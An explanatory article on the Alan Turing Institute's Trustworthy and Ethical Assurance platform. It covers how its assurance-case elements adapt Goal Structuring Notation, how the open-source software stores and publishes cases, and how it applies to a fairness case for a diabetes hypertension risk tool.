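# The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform of the Alan Turing Institute: design and argument structure

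## The parts of a TEA argument and how they adapt Goal Structuring Notation

The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform is an open-source web tool for writing assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system or project meets a stated goal in a stated context. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, built it with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York. Besides the editor, the platform has online courses and a public area where teams share their cases. According to the TEA Platform's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, its purpose is to help a project team work out how to assure stakeholders or users that a principle such as explainability or safety has held across the whole life of a technology, from design to deployment.

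The method grew out of safety engineering. Burr and Leslie's *Ethical Assurance* (2021) took a form of argument that engineers already used for safety and extended it to fairness, sustainability, accountability and explainability. They pointed out that safety and reliability do not cover every concern, since a power station can run safely and reliably and still pollute.

### Assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation

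An assurance case starts with its conclusion, a claim about a system, such as that an industrial press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant. Narrower claims below it give reasons to believe it, and test reports, analyses and records at the bottom support those claims. The Alan Turing Institute's *Pouring Your First Cup of TEA*, the platform's introductory tutorial, quotes Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis to explain that a case needs both argument and evidence, because the argument would be unfounded without evidence and the evidence unexplained without the argument.

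Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing such arguments, originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its users maintain the rules through the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). The current rules are in Version 3 of the group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

GSN has six main elements, illustrated here with the press. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim, such as "the press is safe to operate" or, lower down, "a cage surrounds the motor and drive belts". A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it, such as an argument that addresses each operating hazard in turn. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence, such as an inspection report on the cage. A context supplies a definition or limits the scope of a claim, for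 example by specifying the press and plant it covers. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, such as that the list of hazards is complete. A justification gives the author's rationale for a goal or strategy, such as that an industry standard permits the approach.

Two kinds of arrow join these elements. "SupportedBy" arrows run from a goal down to whatever supports it, and "InContextOf" arrows run to contexts, assumptions and justifications. Placing two goals below another is a claim that the parent goal is true if both of them are. A context or assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, while a justification applies only to that element. The arrows may not form a loop, so no goal can support itself.

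### The elements of a TEA case

TEA keeps most of this but renames some elements. The TEA Platform's *Element Types Guide* lists four core elements (goal claim, property claim, strategy and evidence) and three attributes that attach to them (context, assumption and justification).

The goal claim is the top-level statement that the case is meant to justify. It is normative, meaning that it states what should be true of the system, and it has to be broad enough to cover everything the team wants to assure. One of the guide's good examples is "The system is sufficiently safe for use in the intended context". A broad claim can easily be vague, though. Burr and Leslie reject "This decision support tool is fair" because it doesn't specify which notion of fairness the team means. Their revised version names the tool, its users (healthcare professionals in a formal healthcare setting) and the value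 concerned (health equity). A goal claim can also be too narrow. The GSN standard calls this "jumping ahead", as when an author writes that the machinery has interlocks when the real objective is to reduce the risk from a hazard.

Property claims are the lower-level, testable statements that support the goal claim or one another. They may concern the system ("The model achieves greater than 95% accuracy on the validation dataset") or the project, such as who took part in a decision. The guide's main requirement is that a property claim could be false. If no evidence could validate a statement, or it could not conceivably be wrong, it cannot support the argument, because the evidence would look the same whatever the facts were.

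A team can easily write an instruction where the argument needs a claim, as Burr and Leslie's running example of a hospital triage tool shows. One of their first-pass property statements says that, during data analysis, the team must consider whether unequal access to diagnosis has damaged the training data. No finding could make that instruction false. They then rewrite it as a claim that the team consulted a panel of experts to assess the dataset independently and ensure that it had minimised the effect of bias. This version can be false, but it combines two claims. Minutes of the meeting would be evidence that the panel met, but not of how much bias remained. GSN requires each goal to contain a single statement, which would be a good rule for TEA authors too. A claim can also be falsifiable and still contribute almost nothing, as with "Some hazards have been identified", an example from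 the GSN standard.

A strategy is an optional element that describes how a claim splits into sub-arguments, without making a claim about the system. "Argument over lifecycle stages: data collection, training, deployment, monitoring" is a good example. A bad example from the GSN standard is "Interlocks used", which is a claim about the machine and can't be supported with evidence when it is written as a strategy. Even a well-worded strategy can imply a claim. An argument "over accuracy, fairness and reliability" suggests that those are the attributes that matter. If a reader could reasonably dispute that, the author needs to defend the choice in a justification or a property claim.

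Evidence is an artefact that supports one or more property claims. The guide sorts it into four types:

| Type | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | System performance | Test results, benchmarks, error rates |
| Process | Procedures | Audits, certifications, reviews |
| Stakeholder | Input from people | Surveys, interviews, workshop outputs |
| Standards | Compliance | ISO certifications, regulatory approvals |

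Certifications appear under two headings, so the list works better as a prompt for what to look for than as a strict classification. Good evidence is specific, such as a survey of 200 representative users in which 87% were satisfied with the quality of explanations, or a named organisation's dated fairness audit with its result. TEA differs slightly from GSN here because its model examples include the finding in the evidence, while a GSN solution only points to an item and contains no claim. In 2021 Burr and Leslie had put the finding in a separate element, the "evidential claim", between the property claim and the document.

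The TEA Platform glossary defines three tests for evidence. Relevance is how directly the evidence supports the claim it is linked to, reliability is how trustworthy its source is, and sufficiency is whether there is enough of it. The GSN standard's advice to reviewers shows how evidence can fail each test. Test results for an earlier version of the software may not be relevant to the current one. Evidence from an unqualified tool or an inexperienced analyst is less reliable. Counting documents is not enough to judge sufficiency, because two analyses that start from the same flawed model are not independent and may provide little more support than one. Burr and Leslie apply sufficiency to the evidence for a single claim and also to the whole case for the goal.

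The remaining three terms, context, assumption and justification, are easy to confuse. Context sets the definitions and conditions of use within which a claim is meant to hold, while an assumption is something the argument takes as true without offering evidence. The guide gives nearly the same example for both. Its context is that trained clinicians operate the system, and its assumption is that users have received the mandatory training. If an untrained person uses the system, that use falls outside the case when training is stated as context, but it makes a premise of the argument false when training is stated as an assumption. Evidence belongs in neither, and the GSN standard gives a fault tree attached as context as a typical mistake. An assumption also shouldn't cover something the team could readily check. The guide's example, that training data match the data in deployment, is reasonable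 before launch but much weaker once the system is running and the team can compare the two. A justification records why the team chose a claim, strategy or measure, for instance that it picked its fairness metrics after workshops with stakeholders.

### Which links TEA permits

The editor blocks links that break the method's rules. The table compares those rules with the corresponding ones in Version 3 of the GSN standard, treating both kinds of TEA claim as GSN goals and TEA evidence as GSN solutions.

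| Parent | Child | TEA | GSN Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | Strategy | Yes | Yes |
| Goal claim | Property claim | Yes | Yes |
| Goal claim | Evidence | No | Yes |
| Property claim | Property claim | Yes | Yes |
| Property claim | Strategy | Yes | Yes |
| Property claim | Evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Strategy | Property claim | Yes | Yes |
| Strategy | Strategy or evidence | No | No |
| Goal claim, property claim or strategy | Context, assumption or justification | Yes | Yes |
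| Evidence | Anything | No | No |

Only one row differs. In GSN, an author may attach a solution directly to any goal, including the top one. TEA requires at least one property claim between the goal claim and the evidence, so the shortest complete argument has three levels. A team that claims "the system is fair" and offers an audit as evidence must therefore also state what the audit is supposed to have shown.

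The GSN standard advises against the same fault, which it calls a "leap of faith". Its example is a claim that a plant meets a defence-in-depth requirement, supported only by "Plant design". TEA turns only part of this advice into a rule. An author can still make the same leap from a property claim to its evidence, and can satisfy the rule by rewording the goal slightly and calling the result a property claim.

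The TEA Platform's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform Standard* (draft, April 2024) also differed from GSN by giving each property claim exactly one parent. Evidence could have many parents, as any element can in GSN. Under the draft rule, a claim that the training data are representative would have to appear twice if it supported both a fairness strand and an accuracy strand. The later guide still allows evidence to be shared and sets no limit on a claim's parents.

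### Why TEA separates goal claims from property claims

The ban on evidence directly under the goal claim depends on TEA's distinction between goal claims and property claims. In GSN, every claim is a goal, including those directly above the evidence. According to a footnote in the Alan Turing Institute tutorial, property claims have the same type as goal claims, which keeps TEA consistent with GSN, and the separate name is a "descriptive layer" to better represent ethical deliberation and reflection.

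Burr and Leslie argue that ethical principles do not by themselves settle what anyone should do. Respect for autonomy, for example, means something different for a chatbot that helps to educate children than for one that helps to assess people with mental health disorders, where a clinician may have to restrict some patients' freedom while still respecting their autonomy in care. A team therefore has to specify the principle for its own project, preferably with domain experts and the people whom the system affects. It states that specification in the property claims. *Fair by design* (2024), which applies TEA to a clinical decision support system, likewise describes its intermediate claims as specifying the top-level claim and making it operational. In *Annexe 5*, the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, similarly describes claims as the properties a team must assure to realise its normative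 goals.

The distinction between goals and property claims adds little logically. A property claim is a proposition that needs support, exactly like a goal, and apart from the evidence rule, nothing in the link table depends on the difference. An ethical argument doesn't need the distinction either. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) sets out a whole ethical case in GSN, with an imagined robo-taxi service as its example, and uses ordinary goals throughout.

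Separating the goal from the property claims is more likely to bring a practical gain. It prompts newcomers to say what "fair" means before they look for a test result, and it helps reviewers sort their objections. For example, a reviewer can object to the step from the goal to the properties if they think the team chose the wrong notion of fairness, or to a single property claim if they doubt an accuracy figure. But property claims can also contain judgements. One of the Turing Institute's own, "User training is sufficient to interpret the behaviour of the system", depends on how much understanding is enough. Calling it a property could make a contestable judgement look like a measurement. No published comparison of teams working with and without the separation settles how much it helps.

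Apart from the split, TEA adapts GSN mostly by leaving parts of it out. Burr and Leslie deliberately chose simplicity over completeness so that people without engineering training could take part, accepting that TEA can express less than GSN. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin*, likewise describe TEA as focusing on GSN while sparing users its detailed guidance. TEA's element list has no counterpart to GSN's small hollow diamond, which marks a goal or strategy as deliberately undeveloped. A reader who finds a property claim with nothing under it therefore cannot tell from the elements alone whether the team ran out of time or thought the claim obvious.

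### How the treatment of context changed

TEA's rules on context have become more like GSN's over two years. In the draft standard of April 2024, context could attach only to the goal claim. A condition that applied to a single property claim had to be written into that claim or attached to the goal claim, where it would seem to restrict the whole case. Assumptions and justifications were not yet elements. The *TEA-DT Workshop Cheatsheet*, from June 2024, told teams to record assumptions in the comments while the developers added the feature.

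The 2025 tutorial allowed context on goal claims, property claims and strategies, the same places GSN allows it. By February 2026, the guide had reclassified context as an attribute, alongside assumptions and justifications, but still allowed it in those places. The terminology has not fully settled. The glossary and the TEA Platform course page *Your First Sip of TEA* still use the term "context elements", and Keane and colleagues count all seven parts as core elements.

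In TEA, an attribute belongs to the claim it is attached to. This fits the guide's point that nobody can assure that an aircraft is safe without specifying who flies it, where, and in what weather. GSN is more explicit about which claims a context applies to. Its standard applies a context to everything below it and warns authors not to narrow a term in lower claims and leave part of the higher claim unsupported. The TEA guide only advises adding context to a property claim when its conditions are narrower than the goal's. Suppose the goal covers all hospital staff, but a property claim about documentation holds only for staff who read English. The narrower context is accurate and TEA allows the link, but the argument leaves the goal unsupported for staff who don't read English.

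### A small example, and what the link rules cannot check

The Turing Institute's teaching material uses an "explainable" AI system as an example several times. The tutorial starts with a bare goal and lists the questions it leaves open, such as who needs the explanation and whether users see how uncertain a prediction is. The Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* gives a more specific goal with three property claims, and labels the result incomplete. The following illustrative case draws on this material. Its hospital setting is based on a contrast in the tutorial, but the strategies, claim P2 and the details of the evidence are invented.

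- Goal claim G1: The outputs of the AI system are explainable by trained professionals.
  - Context: Clinicians use the system in a hospital, after training.
  - Strategy S1: Argument over the design of the system.
    - Property claim P1: The model used is intrinsically interpretable. Evidence: a description of the model's architecture.
    - Property claim P2: Every output appears with a measure of its uncertainty. Evidence: results of interface tests.
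  - Strategy S2: Argument over the support that users receive.
    - Property claim P3: User training is sufficient to interpret the behaviour of the system. Evidence: the course syllabus and attendance record.
    - Property claim P4: Accessible documentation is available to help users form explanations. Evidence: the user manual.

Every link here is valid in TEA and would be in GSN, but the evidence for P3 is weak on relevance. The syllabus and the register show that a course took place, but not that anyone who finished it can interpret the system. Burr and Leslie, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, call the missing step a warrant, which is the reason why the evidence supports the claim. The team could state as an assumption on P3 that clinicians who complete the course can interpret the outputs. They could not attach this assumption to the evidence, which takes no attributes. Stating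 it would make the gap visible to readers but would not close it.

Suppose someone tests 40 clinicians after the course and only 15 can explain an output correctly. P3 is then false by any reasonable standard, but the diagram is still valid. The goal claim can also be false when all four property claims are true, because together they don't guarantee it. For example, the model might be a simple weighted sum, which counts as interpretable, but have 300 overlapping inputs, so that no clinician at a bedside could say why one patient scored higher than another.

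The rules can also exclude good support. If nearly all of the 40 clinicians had explained the outputs correctly, that test would bear more directly on G1 than anything in the list. TEA would still not allow the team to attach it directly to G1, however strong the evidence. The team would first have to write a property claim about what clinicians could do in the test, which is a small and probably worthwhile task.

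The GSN standard states that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument. In the review it describes, a reviewer first works out what the argument is, then looks for structural faults such as circular support or stranded evidence, which software can partly detect. TEA's link rules belong to this structural step. The reviewer then makes the harder judgements: whether the author has explained enough for a reader to follow, whether the premises are strong enough for the conclusion, and whether the cited evidence exists and supports the claims as stated.

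The later stages have no natural end, because a new fact can always turn up. The standard's example is a driver doing 80 mph who seems to be breaking the speed limit until someone mentions that the road is private. Burr and Leslie accept that ethical assurance cases also stay open to revision. They count this as an advantage because it gives the people affected by a system a continuing reason to question the case. But those people need time, access and enough knowledge of the field to do this. In the hospital example, someone would have to know to ask whether the clinicians had ever sat a test.

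## How the open-source software stores, checks and publishes a case

The TEA editor is a web page where a team draws its argument as a diagram. A database stores every claim, link and comment. The hospital team with the "explainable" AI system would start by clicking "New Case" and entering a name, a description and a colour. To add the goal claim, a team member picks an element type from the toolbar and clicks on the canvas. The browser draws the new box immediately, but if the server fails to save it, the browser removes the box and shows an error message. Selecting a box opens a panel for editing its text, and changes save automatically.

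According to the TEA Platform's *Assurance Case Editor*, only one person can edit a case at a time. The first person to start editing locks the case, and everyone else sees "Case is being edited" until that person saves or the lock times out. Deleting an element also deletes the elements beneath it, after a warning. Colleagues can comment on individual elements, or switch from the diagram to a table to look for gaps.

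The editor blocks links between the wrong types of element, but the team has to find most other faults itself. The review checklist in the TEA Platform's *Platform Basics* covers claims without evidence and strategies that nobody has carried out. The developers plan to add automatic completeness checking as a plugin, but the TEA Platform's *Plugin Ecosystem* lists all plugins as "coming soon" and puts their development after version 1.0. Part of that check would be easy to write, since a program only has to find property claims with no child and no evidence link, but automatically judging the quality of the evidence would be much harder.

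### The data model

Every box in the diagram is the same kind of database record, which the TEA Platform's *Assurance Case Model* calls an AssuranceElement. Its `elementType` field gives its type and its `parentId` field identifies the element above it, so the elements form a tree. One test report may support several claims, so each pairing of an item of evidence with a claim has its own record, called an EvidenceLink.

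The following records show how the database might store claim P3 from the hospital case, with a test as its evidence. The content is invented, and short labels replace the software's long unique identifiers (UUIDs).

```json
[
  {
    "record": "AssuranceElement",
    "id": "claim-3",
    "elementType": "PROPERTY_CLAIM",
    "parentId": "strategy-2",
    "name": "P3",
    "description": "User training is sufficient to interpret the behaviour of the system"
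  },
  {
    "record": "AssuranceElement",
    "id": "evidence-3",
    "elementType": "EVIDENCE",
    "parentId": "claim-3",
    "name": "E3",
    "description": "After the course, 36 of 40 clinicians explained a test output correctly",
    "url": "post-course-test.pdf"
  },
  {
    "record": "EvidenceLink",
    "evidenceId": "evidence-3",
    "claimId": "claim-3"
  }
]
```

If the clinicians used the manual during the test, the result might also support P4, the claim about documentation. The team could then add a second EvidenceLink from E3 to P4 without copying the evidence. The database would store this link, but the diagram would not show it, because the editor's published code samples draw lines only from `parentId`. In those samples, deleting P3 also deletes its child E3, so P4 would lose that evidence too. The running program may handle both cases better.

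Each claim has a single `parentId` and no equivalent of the EvidenceLink, so the database keeps the draft standard's limit of one parent per claim. A team that repeats a claim elsewhere in its argument must update both copies separately.

The model can also store context, assumptions and justifications in two places: in an element's text fields or as separate elements. This may be why TEA's own teaching material describes them sometimes as elements and sometimes as attributes. A program that lists a case's assumptions would need to search both places.

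### Modules, away goals and contracts

The database supports ten element types. The editor's documentation covers eight of them, and the quick reference for users lists only five (goal claim, property claim, strategy, evidence and context).

| Stored type | GSN shape | Documented in the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | Yes |
| Property claim | Rectangle | Yes |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Yes |
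| Evidence | Circle | Yes |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Yes |
| Assumption | Ellipse marked "A" | Yes |
| Justification | Ellipse marked "J" | Yes |
| Module | Rectangle with a smaller one at the top left | Yes |
| Away goal | Rectangle with a line across its lower half | No |
| Contract | Rectangle with smaller ones at the top left and bottom right | No |

Modules, away goals and contracts let one argument draw on another. Suppose a company supplies the hospital's model and has its own assurance case for it. Under the rules of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, a module reference brings in the company's whole argument. An away goal repeats a single claim from that argument, such as that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and leaves its support in the company's case. If the hospital team uses an away goal, it also asserts that the claim's context is consistent with its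 own. For example, estimates that the company checked only on adults would not support a claim about a children's ward.

A contract is a separate module that records how one argument supports another. It helps when the hospital has not yet chosen a supplier or expects to change supplier, because the team can replace the supporting argument without rewriting its own argument.

TEA's support for modular arguments looks unfinished. An away goal repeats a claim from another case, but the documented fields of an element include none for identifying that claim or case. In early 2024 the developers' notes, *TEA Platform (Phase 3 Planning)*, listed modularity among the things TEA lacked and suggested an "Advanced option" for experienced users. Each case now has either a standard or an advanced mode setting, which may have come from that suggestion, but the data model's documentation does not explain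 what the setting changes.

### Sharing, exporting and publishing

A team can share a case at four permission levels, each of which includes the previous ones. "View" lets someone read the case, "comment" lets them comment on it, "edit" lets them change the argument, and "admin" lets them manage the case. People can receive permissions individually or through a team, and whoever creates a case automatically has admin rights.

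Users can also export a case as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and re-import it. The team's earlier draft format, *TEA Case Schema*, nested property claims inside the goal but kept strategies and contexts in separate lists, with no field linking them to a claim. The current model fixes this by giving every element a parent field. It also drops the draft's label for whether a property claim concerns the system or the project, which would have helped reviewers see how much of a case rests on procedure.

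JSON is convenient for backups but less so for moving a case to another safety-case tool. The planning notes record a debate about switching to XMI, the format used by the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), an industry standard for exchanging assurance cases between programs. An adviser from King's College London warned the developers that JSON makes it difficult to check cross-references and uniqueness. The developers kept JSON and list SACM and GSN import and export as future plugins.

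A case moves through three stages: draft, ready to publish and published. Publishing it creates a release with a version number, a snapshot of the case and a setting that turns public comments on or off. Other users can then find the case in the platform's Discover section. The snapshot gives readers a fixed version to cite even if the team keeps editing. It probably doesn't preserve the evidence, though, because an evidence element stores the address of a document. If someone replaced a hospital's test report with a new one at the same address, the old release would point to the new report.

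None of the documented stages requires an independent review, so "published" means only that the team has made the case public. A published case may not be permanent either. The TEA Platform's *Docker Quickstart* calls the public website a live demo and warns that its data "is periodically cleared", although the platform's *API Reference* lists the same website as the production version. A team that needs its case to last would be safer keeping an exported copy or running the software itself.

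### How far defeaters answer the worry about one-sided arguments

People who write an assurance case want to reach its conclusion, so they can easily collect support and overlook problems. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the crash of an RAF Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 as an example of this confirmation bias. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the accident criticised the aircraft's safety case. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) relates GSN's new notation for challenges to his criticisms of bias.

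TEA calls a challenge a defeater. The `isDefeater` field can mark any element as a defeater, and `defeatsElementId` identifies the element it challenges. A defeater can also challenge another defeater, so a team can record both an objection and its rebuttal.

Unlike GSN, the documented model has no way to challenge a link between elements. Suppose a reviewer points out that the 40 clinicians in the hospital test were all volunteers. The result is still correct, but it supports P3 less strongly because volunteers may be keener than their colleagues. P3 may still be true. In GSN the reviewer can challenge the arrow between the two, and the standard warns against challenging sound evidence when the problem is how the author uses it. In TEA the reviewer has to challenge P3 or E3, although the weakness is in the link between them. To work around this, the team could add a property claim that the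 volunteers are typical of all the clinicians, which the reviewer could then challenge.

TEA also requires less of authors than some other methods. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous assurance cases, calls for a systematic, documented search for defeaters throughout development, because outside reviewers tend to be involved only occasionally and late. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under this method, a case is incomplete until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. TEA has no documented field for recording whether a defeater is open, dismissed or accepted, and no rule that stops a team from publishing a case with open defeaters.

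Even a long list of defeaters can mislead, because some defeaters make an argument look more rigorous than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls these "confidence-inflating" and recommends recording each defeater's severity and the reasons for including or dismissing it, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. A TEA team could write these reasons in an element's description or in a comment, but the software does not prompt for them.

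Adding a defeater presumably requires edit permission, because a defeater is an element. A reviewer who can only comment would then have to ask someone with edit permission to turn an objection into a defeater, and anyone with that permission could delete it. Readers of a published case may be unable even to comment, since the team can switch off their comments. The editor's documentation doesn't mention defeaters, and its sample code draws no line from a defeater to its target.

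Defeaters are therefore useful mainly to authors who already want to look for faults. Language models could supply objections that a team has not thought of, and *CoDefeater* examined how well they do this in two case studies. In early 2024, TEA's developers similarly considered adding a model as an aid to reflection. The team writing the case would still decide which suggestions to include.

### The repository and the move away from Django

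TEA's code is in a public GitHub repository. The *assuranceplatform* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the licence as MIT, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice.

Developers can run TEA on their own computers with Docker, a program that packages software with everything it needs. Without Docker, they need Node.js 20 or later and a PostgreSQL database. The TEA Platform's *Docker Production Deployment* describes a ready-made package for organisations that want their own permanent copy. The package contains the application and database, and the organisation adds a web server for encrypted connections. This would suit a hospital that doesn't want to put a confidential case on a public website, although the hospital would be responsible for security and backups.

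According to the TEA Platform's *Changelog*, the first release consisted of two programs, a front end in Next.js, a framework for building websites, and a back end in Django, a Python framework. The TEA Platform's *Architecture Overview* now describes a single Next.js 15 application that does both jobs and uses a library called Prisma to reach the database. The database system has been PostgreSQL since the first release.

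The changelog gives no date for the switch. The repository's set-up instructions still included a separate back end when Ecosyste.ms last copied them, in about September 2025. This suggests that the new version reached the main branch after that.

Outside contributors can send bug fixes, tests and improvements to the documentation, and the maintainers ask them to discuss new features first. Each contribution goes through automated checks, and then a maintainer reviews it. The TEA Platform's *Contributing Pull Requests* sets a target of responding within a week. In the year up to about September 2025, proposed code changes took an average of seven days to close, while reported issues took about five months. People who don't write code can post an exported case as a GitHub issue and ask for feedback.

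### Documentation and the TEA Techniques database

The documentation is most complete on installation, the data model and the editor. The training material is much less complete. According to the TEA Platform's *About this Stage*, only the first of four introductory modules is available. The missing modules include the walkthrough that would show new users how to build a case.

Some of the technical pages contradict one another, apparently because they were not updated as quickly as the software. The architecture overview gives addresses beginning `/api/v1/` and has programmers identify themselves with a bearer token, a code sent with each request. The API reference instead gives `/api` and uses the cookie that a browser receives at login. The example case in the API reference also has the number 1 as its identifier, although the data model specifies a UUID. Overall, the API reference is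 no more consistent with the other current pages than the architecture overview is, so a programmer would need to check the code before relying on either.

The version number is also unclear. The TEA Platform's *Versioning and Release Strategy* describes version 0.3.0 as a "research preview" in which breaking changes may come at any time. The changelog stops at 0.2.0, dated "TBD", while the repository's citation file gives version 1.0.0, dated September 2022. The developers' conditions for a true version 1.0 include stable core functions, a final API and a thorough security review. Organisations with sensitive cases should probably assume that the security review is not yet complete.

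The Turing Institute also runs TEA Techniques, a separate website that helps teams find ways to produce evidence. According to the Institute's *Project Information*, a user answers questions about the project and type of model, and the site recommends techniques. Each entry describes a technique, its uses and its limitations, and lists further resources. The hospital team could use the site to look for ways of testing explanations before writing property claims about them.

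The Alan Turing Institute's *Categories* lists 53 techniques for fairness, 52 each for reliability and transparency, 39 for explainability, 19 for safety, seven for privacy and only three for security. Many techniques must appear under several goals, because these figures add up to 225, while an earlier count in Ecosyste.ms' *TEA Techniques* gave a total of 92. The developers intend to make the database available inside the TEA editor, but that is also "coming soon", so for now users have to copy anything they find into their cases by hand.

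### Funding and maintenance

TEA began as a prototype for work with the UK's Ministry of Justice and has since relied on research grants. The Alan Turing Institute lists the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub as the funder from July 2021 to June 2022, and the Assuring Autonomy International Programme from April to December 2023. The BRAID programme funded work on digital twins from March to September 2024. CVD-Net, a research programme on digital twins of the heart and circulation, has supported the project since October 2024, and the institute also supports its continuing development and maintenance.

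The list shows no outside grant for the nine months between the first two awards. Development also depends on few people. Five contributors proposed all 58 code changes in the year to about September 2025, and the maintainers merged 46 of them. The latest dated sign of upkeep is the revised guide to element types, online by February 2026.

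## Case one: arguing that a clinical risk tool is fair across its lifecycle

*Fair by design* applies TEA to a tool that would help clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop hypertension (high blood pressure) within about six months. Marten Kaas, Christopher Burr and colleagues use the tool, which was still in development, to demonstrate the method. Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) also discuss the tool in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* and explain that it was too early to write a full assurance case for it.

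Researchers at the University of York built the model from Connected Bradford, a dataset of health records from the Bradford area in northern England. They kept the 476,000 records of patients with type 2 diabetes and used 42,000 of them for training and testing. The inputs were the 20 variables that appeared most often in the records, such as body mass index (BMI) and blood cell counts. The researchers trained one model with each of four standard machine-learning algorithms, then used a statistical model to combine the predictions.

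### The project lifecycle

The project lifecycle has three phases, each with four stages. The table lists the phases and stages by their names in *Fair by design*, with the fairness question that Burr and colleagues attach to each stage.

| Phase | Stage | What the team does | Fairness question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project design | Project planning | Sets aims and checks whether it needs AI at all | Is the team diverse? |
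| Project design | Problem formulation | Defines the problem and the outcome to predict | Does the proposed solution suit the problem? |
| Project design | Data extraction or procurement | Collects or acquires data | Did the team verify where the data came from? |
| Project design | Data analysis | Looks for gaps and imbalances | Did the team find and reduce biases? |
| Model development | Preprocessing and feature engineering | Cleans the data and chooses inputs | Who cleaned the data, and how? |
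| Model development | Model selection and training | Picks an algorithm and fits it to the data | Are the model and training method appropriate? |
| Model development | Model testing and validation | Measures performance on unseen data | How did the team choose its measures? |
| Model development | Model documentation | Records how the model works and performs | Who can understand the documentation? |
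| System deployment | System implementation | Builds the model into a working system | Does the system fit existing practice? |
| System deployment | User training | Teaches people to use the system | Do users know their role? |
| System deployment | System use and monitoring | Checks performance in real use | Who is responsible for monitoring, and for failures? |
| System deployment | Model updating or deprovisioning | Retrains, replaces or retires the model | Who can start an update, and when? |

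Teams don't always move through the stages in order. They may return to implementation after feedback from user training, or to project planning for a major update.

The lifecycle model comes from Burr and Leslie's *Ethical Assurance*, whose version had 13 stages because it separated model selection from training. They drew it as a spiral, since retiring one system often leads to planning the next. In their view, most technical lifecycles leave out the social decisions made before anyone handles data. One example is a model that predicts which children are "at risk". Its developers might count a child as at risk if social services took the child into care within six months of a visit. If that is a poor stand-in for being at risk, the model could predict it perfectly and still treat families unfairly. The hypertension tool may have a similar problem if its records show only diagnosed hypertension,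 because patients who rarely see a clinician would look healthier than they are.

Burr and Leslie link the lifecycle to a cycle of reflection, action and justification. During reflection, the team decides which ethical goals matter and what must be true of the project or system to meet them. It then acts to make those things true, and justifies the goal with evidence of what it did. In their example of a hospital triage tool, a team reflecting on a district with poor working conditions asks whether the model includes any measure of social risk. If it doesn't, the team can change its plans for collecting data, choose a fairness constraint to apply in training, and check the effect in testing. The team might also conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits and stop the project.

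### From fairness to a goal claim

Teams can use the five SAFE-D principles to choose their goals: sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. Safety comes under sustainability, although some of the Turing Institute's other guidance lists it separately. Teams can also use their own principles.

To narrow a principle such as fairness, the team writes a goal claim that names the technology, the setting and the value at stake, and breaks the principle into "core attributes" that can serve as strategies. The attributes of fairness came from earlier work on mental health apps, headsets and decision support tools. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* describes how researchers and stakeholders developed argument patterns for fairness and explainability after a series of events in 2022. The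 fairness pattern covers bias mitigation, non-exclusion, non-discrimination and equitable impact. Burr and colleagues later replaced non-exclusion with "diversity and inclusivity".

The goal claim in *Fair by design* is that the tool for predicting hypertension "is fair", which is too vague by Burr and Leslie's own standard. A version closer to their template would be "The use of the hypertension risk tool by trained clinicians at diabetes reviews advances health equity without placing an unfair burden on clinicians." A context element could then define health equity. Burr and colleagues use the World Health Organization's definition, the absence of unfair, avoidable and remediable differences in health between groups.

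### The fairness argument, from goal claim to evidence

*Fair by design* discusses what a fairness case should contain at each stage but doesn't give the full argument. In the reconstruction below, the strategy is to argue for the revised goal claim across the three phases. The first three decisions are the York team's, while the decision about user training, the wording of the property claims and most of the evidence are illustrative.

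| Stage | Question | Decision | Property claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis (design) | Are the records biased? | Use 42,000 of the 476,000 records | The chosen records represent the patients whom the tool will serve | Comparison of chosen and excluded patients by age, sex and ethnicity |
| Preprocessing and feature engineering (development) | Who chose the inputs, and how? | Consult a clinician at several points | The inputs match those that clinicians use to judge hypertension risk | Notes of the consultations |
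| Model testing and validation (development) | How did the team choose its measures? | Use the software's default measures | Error rates are acceptable in every patient group | Test results for each group |
| User training (deployment) | Do clinicians know their role? | Let clinicians overrule the tool | Clinicians can overrule a prediction without penalty | Hospital policy and a check that clinicians understand it |

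The claim about the records has the weakest support. The team used fewer than one in ten of the available records, and *Fair by design* doesn't compare the chosen patients with the rest. If the team favoured complete records, for instance, the sample would contain too many people who see a clinician often.

The claim about inputs is better supported because the team consulted a clinician. But data cleaning raises a separate problem, because the team replaced missing values, such as BMI, with the average from other patients' records. Suppose clinics in one neighbourhood rarely record BMI, and their patients have an average BMI of 33 while the average in the data is 29. The model would treat those patients as lighter than they are and might underestimate their risk. *Fair by design* requires the case to justify the method, since other ways of handling missing data would affect fairness differently.

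The team tested its models using accuracy (the share of correct predictions) and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for chance. If 80% of patients never develop hypertension, a model that labels everyone low risk is 80% accurate but has a kappa of zero, because it does no better than chance. Neither measure compares the model's performance across groups of patients. The team chose these measures because its software package included them, and chose its algorithms because other diabetes researchers often used them. Kaas and colleagues see nothing inherently unfair in these choices, but want them justified in the assurance case.

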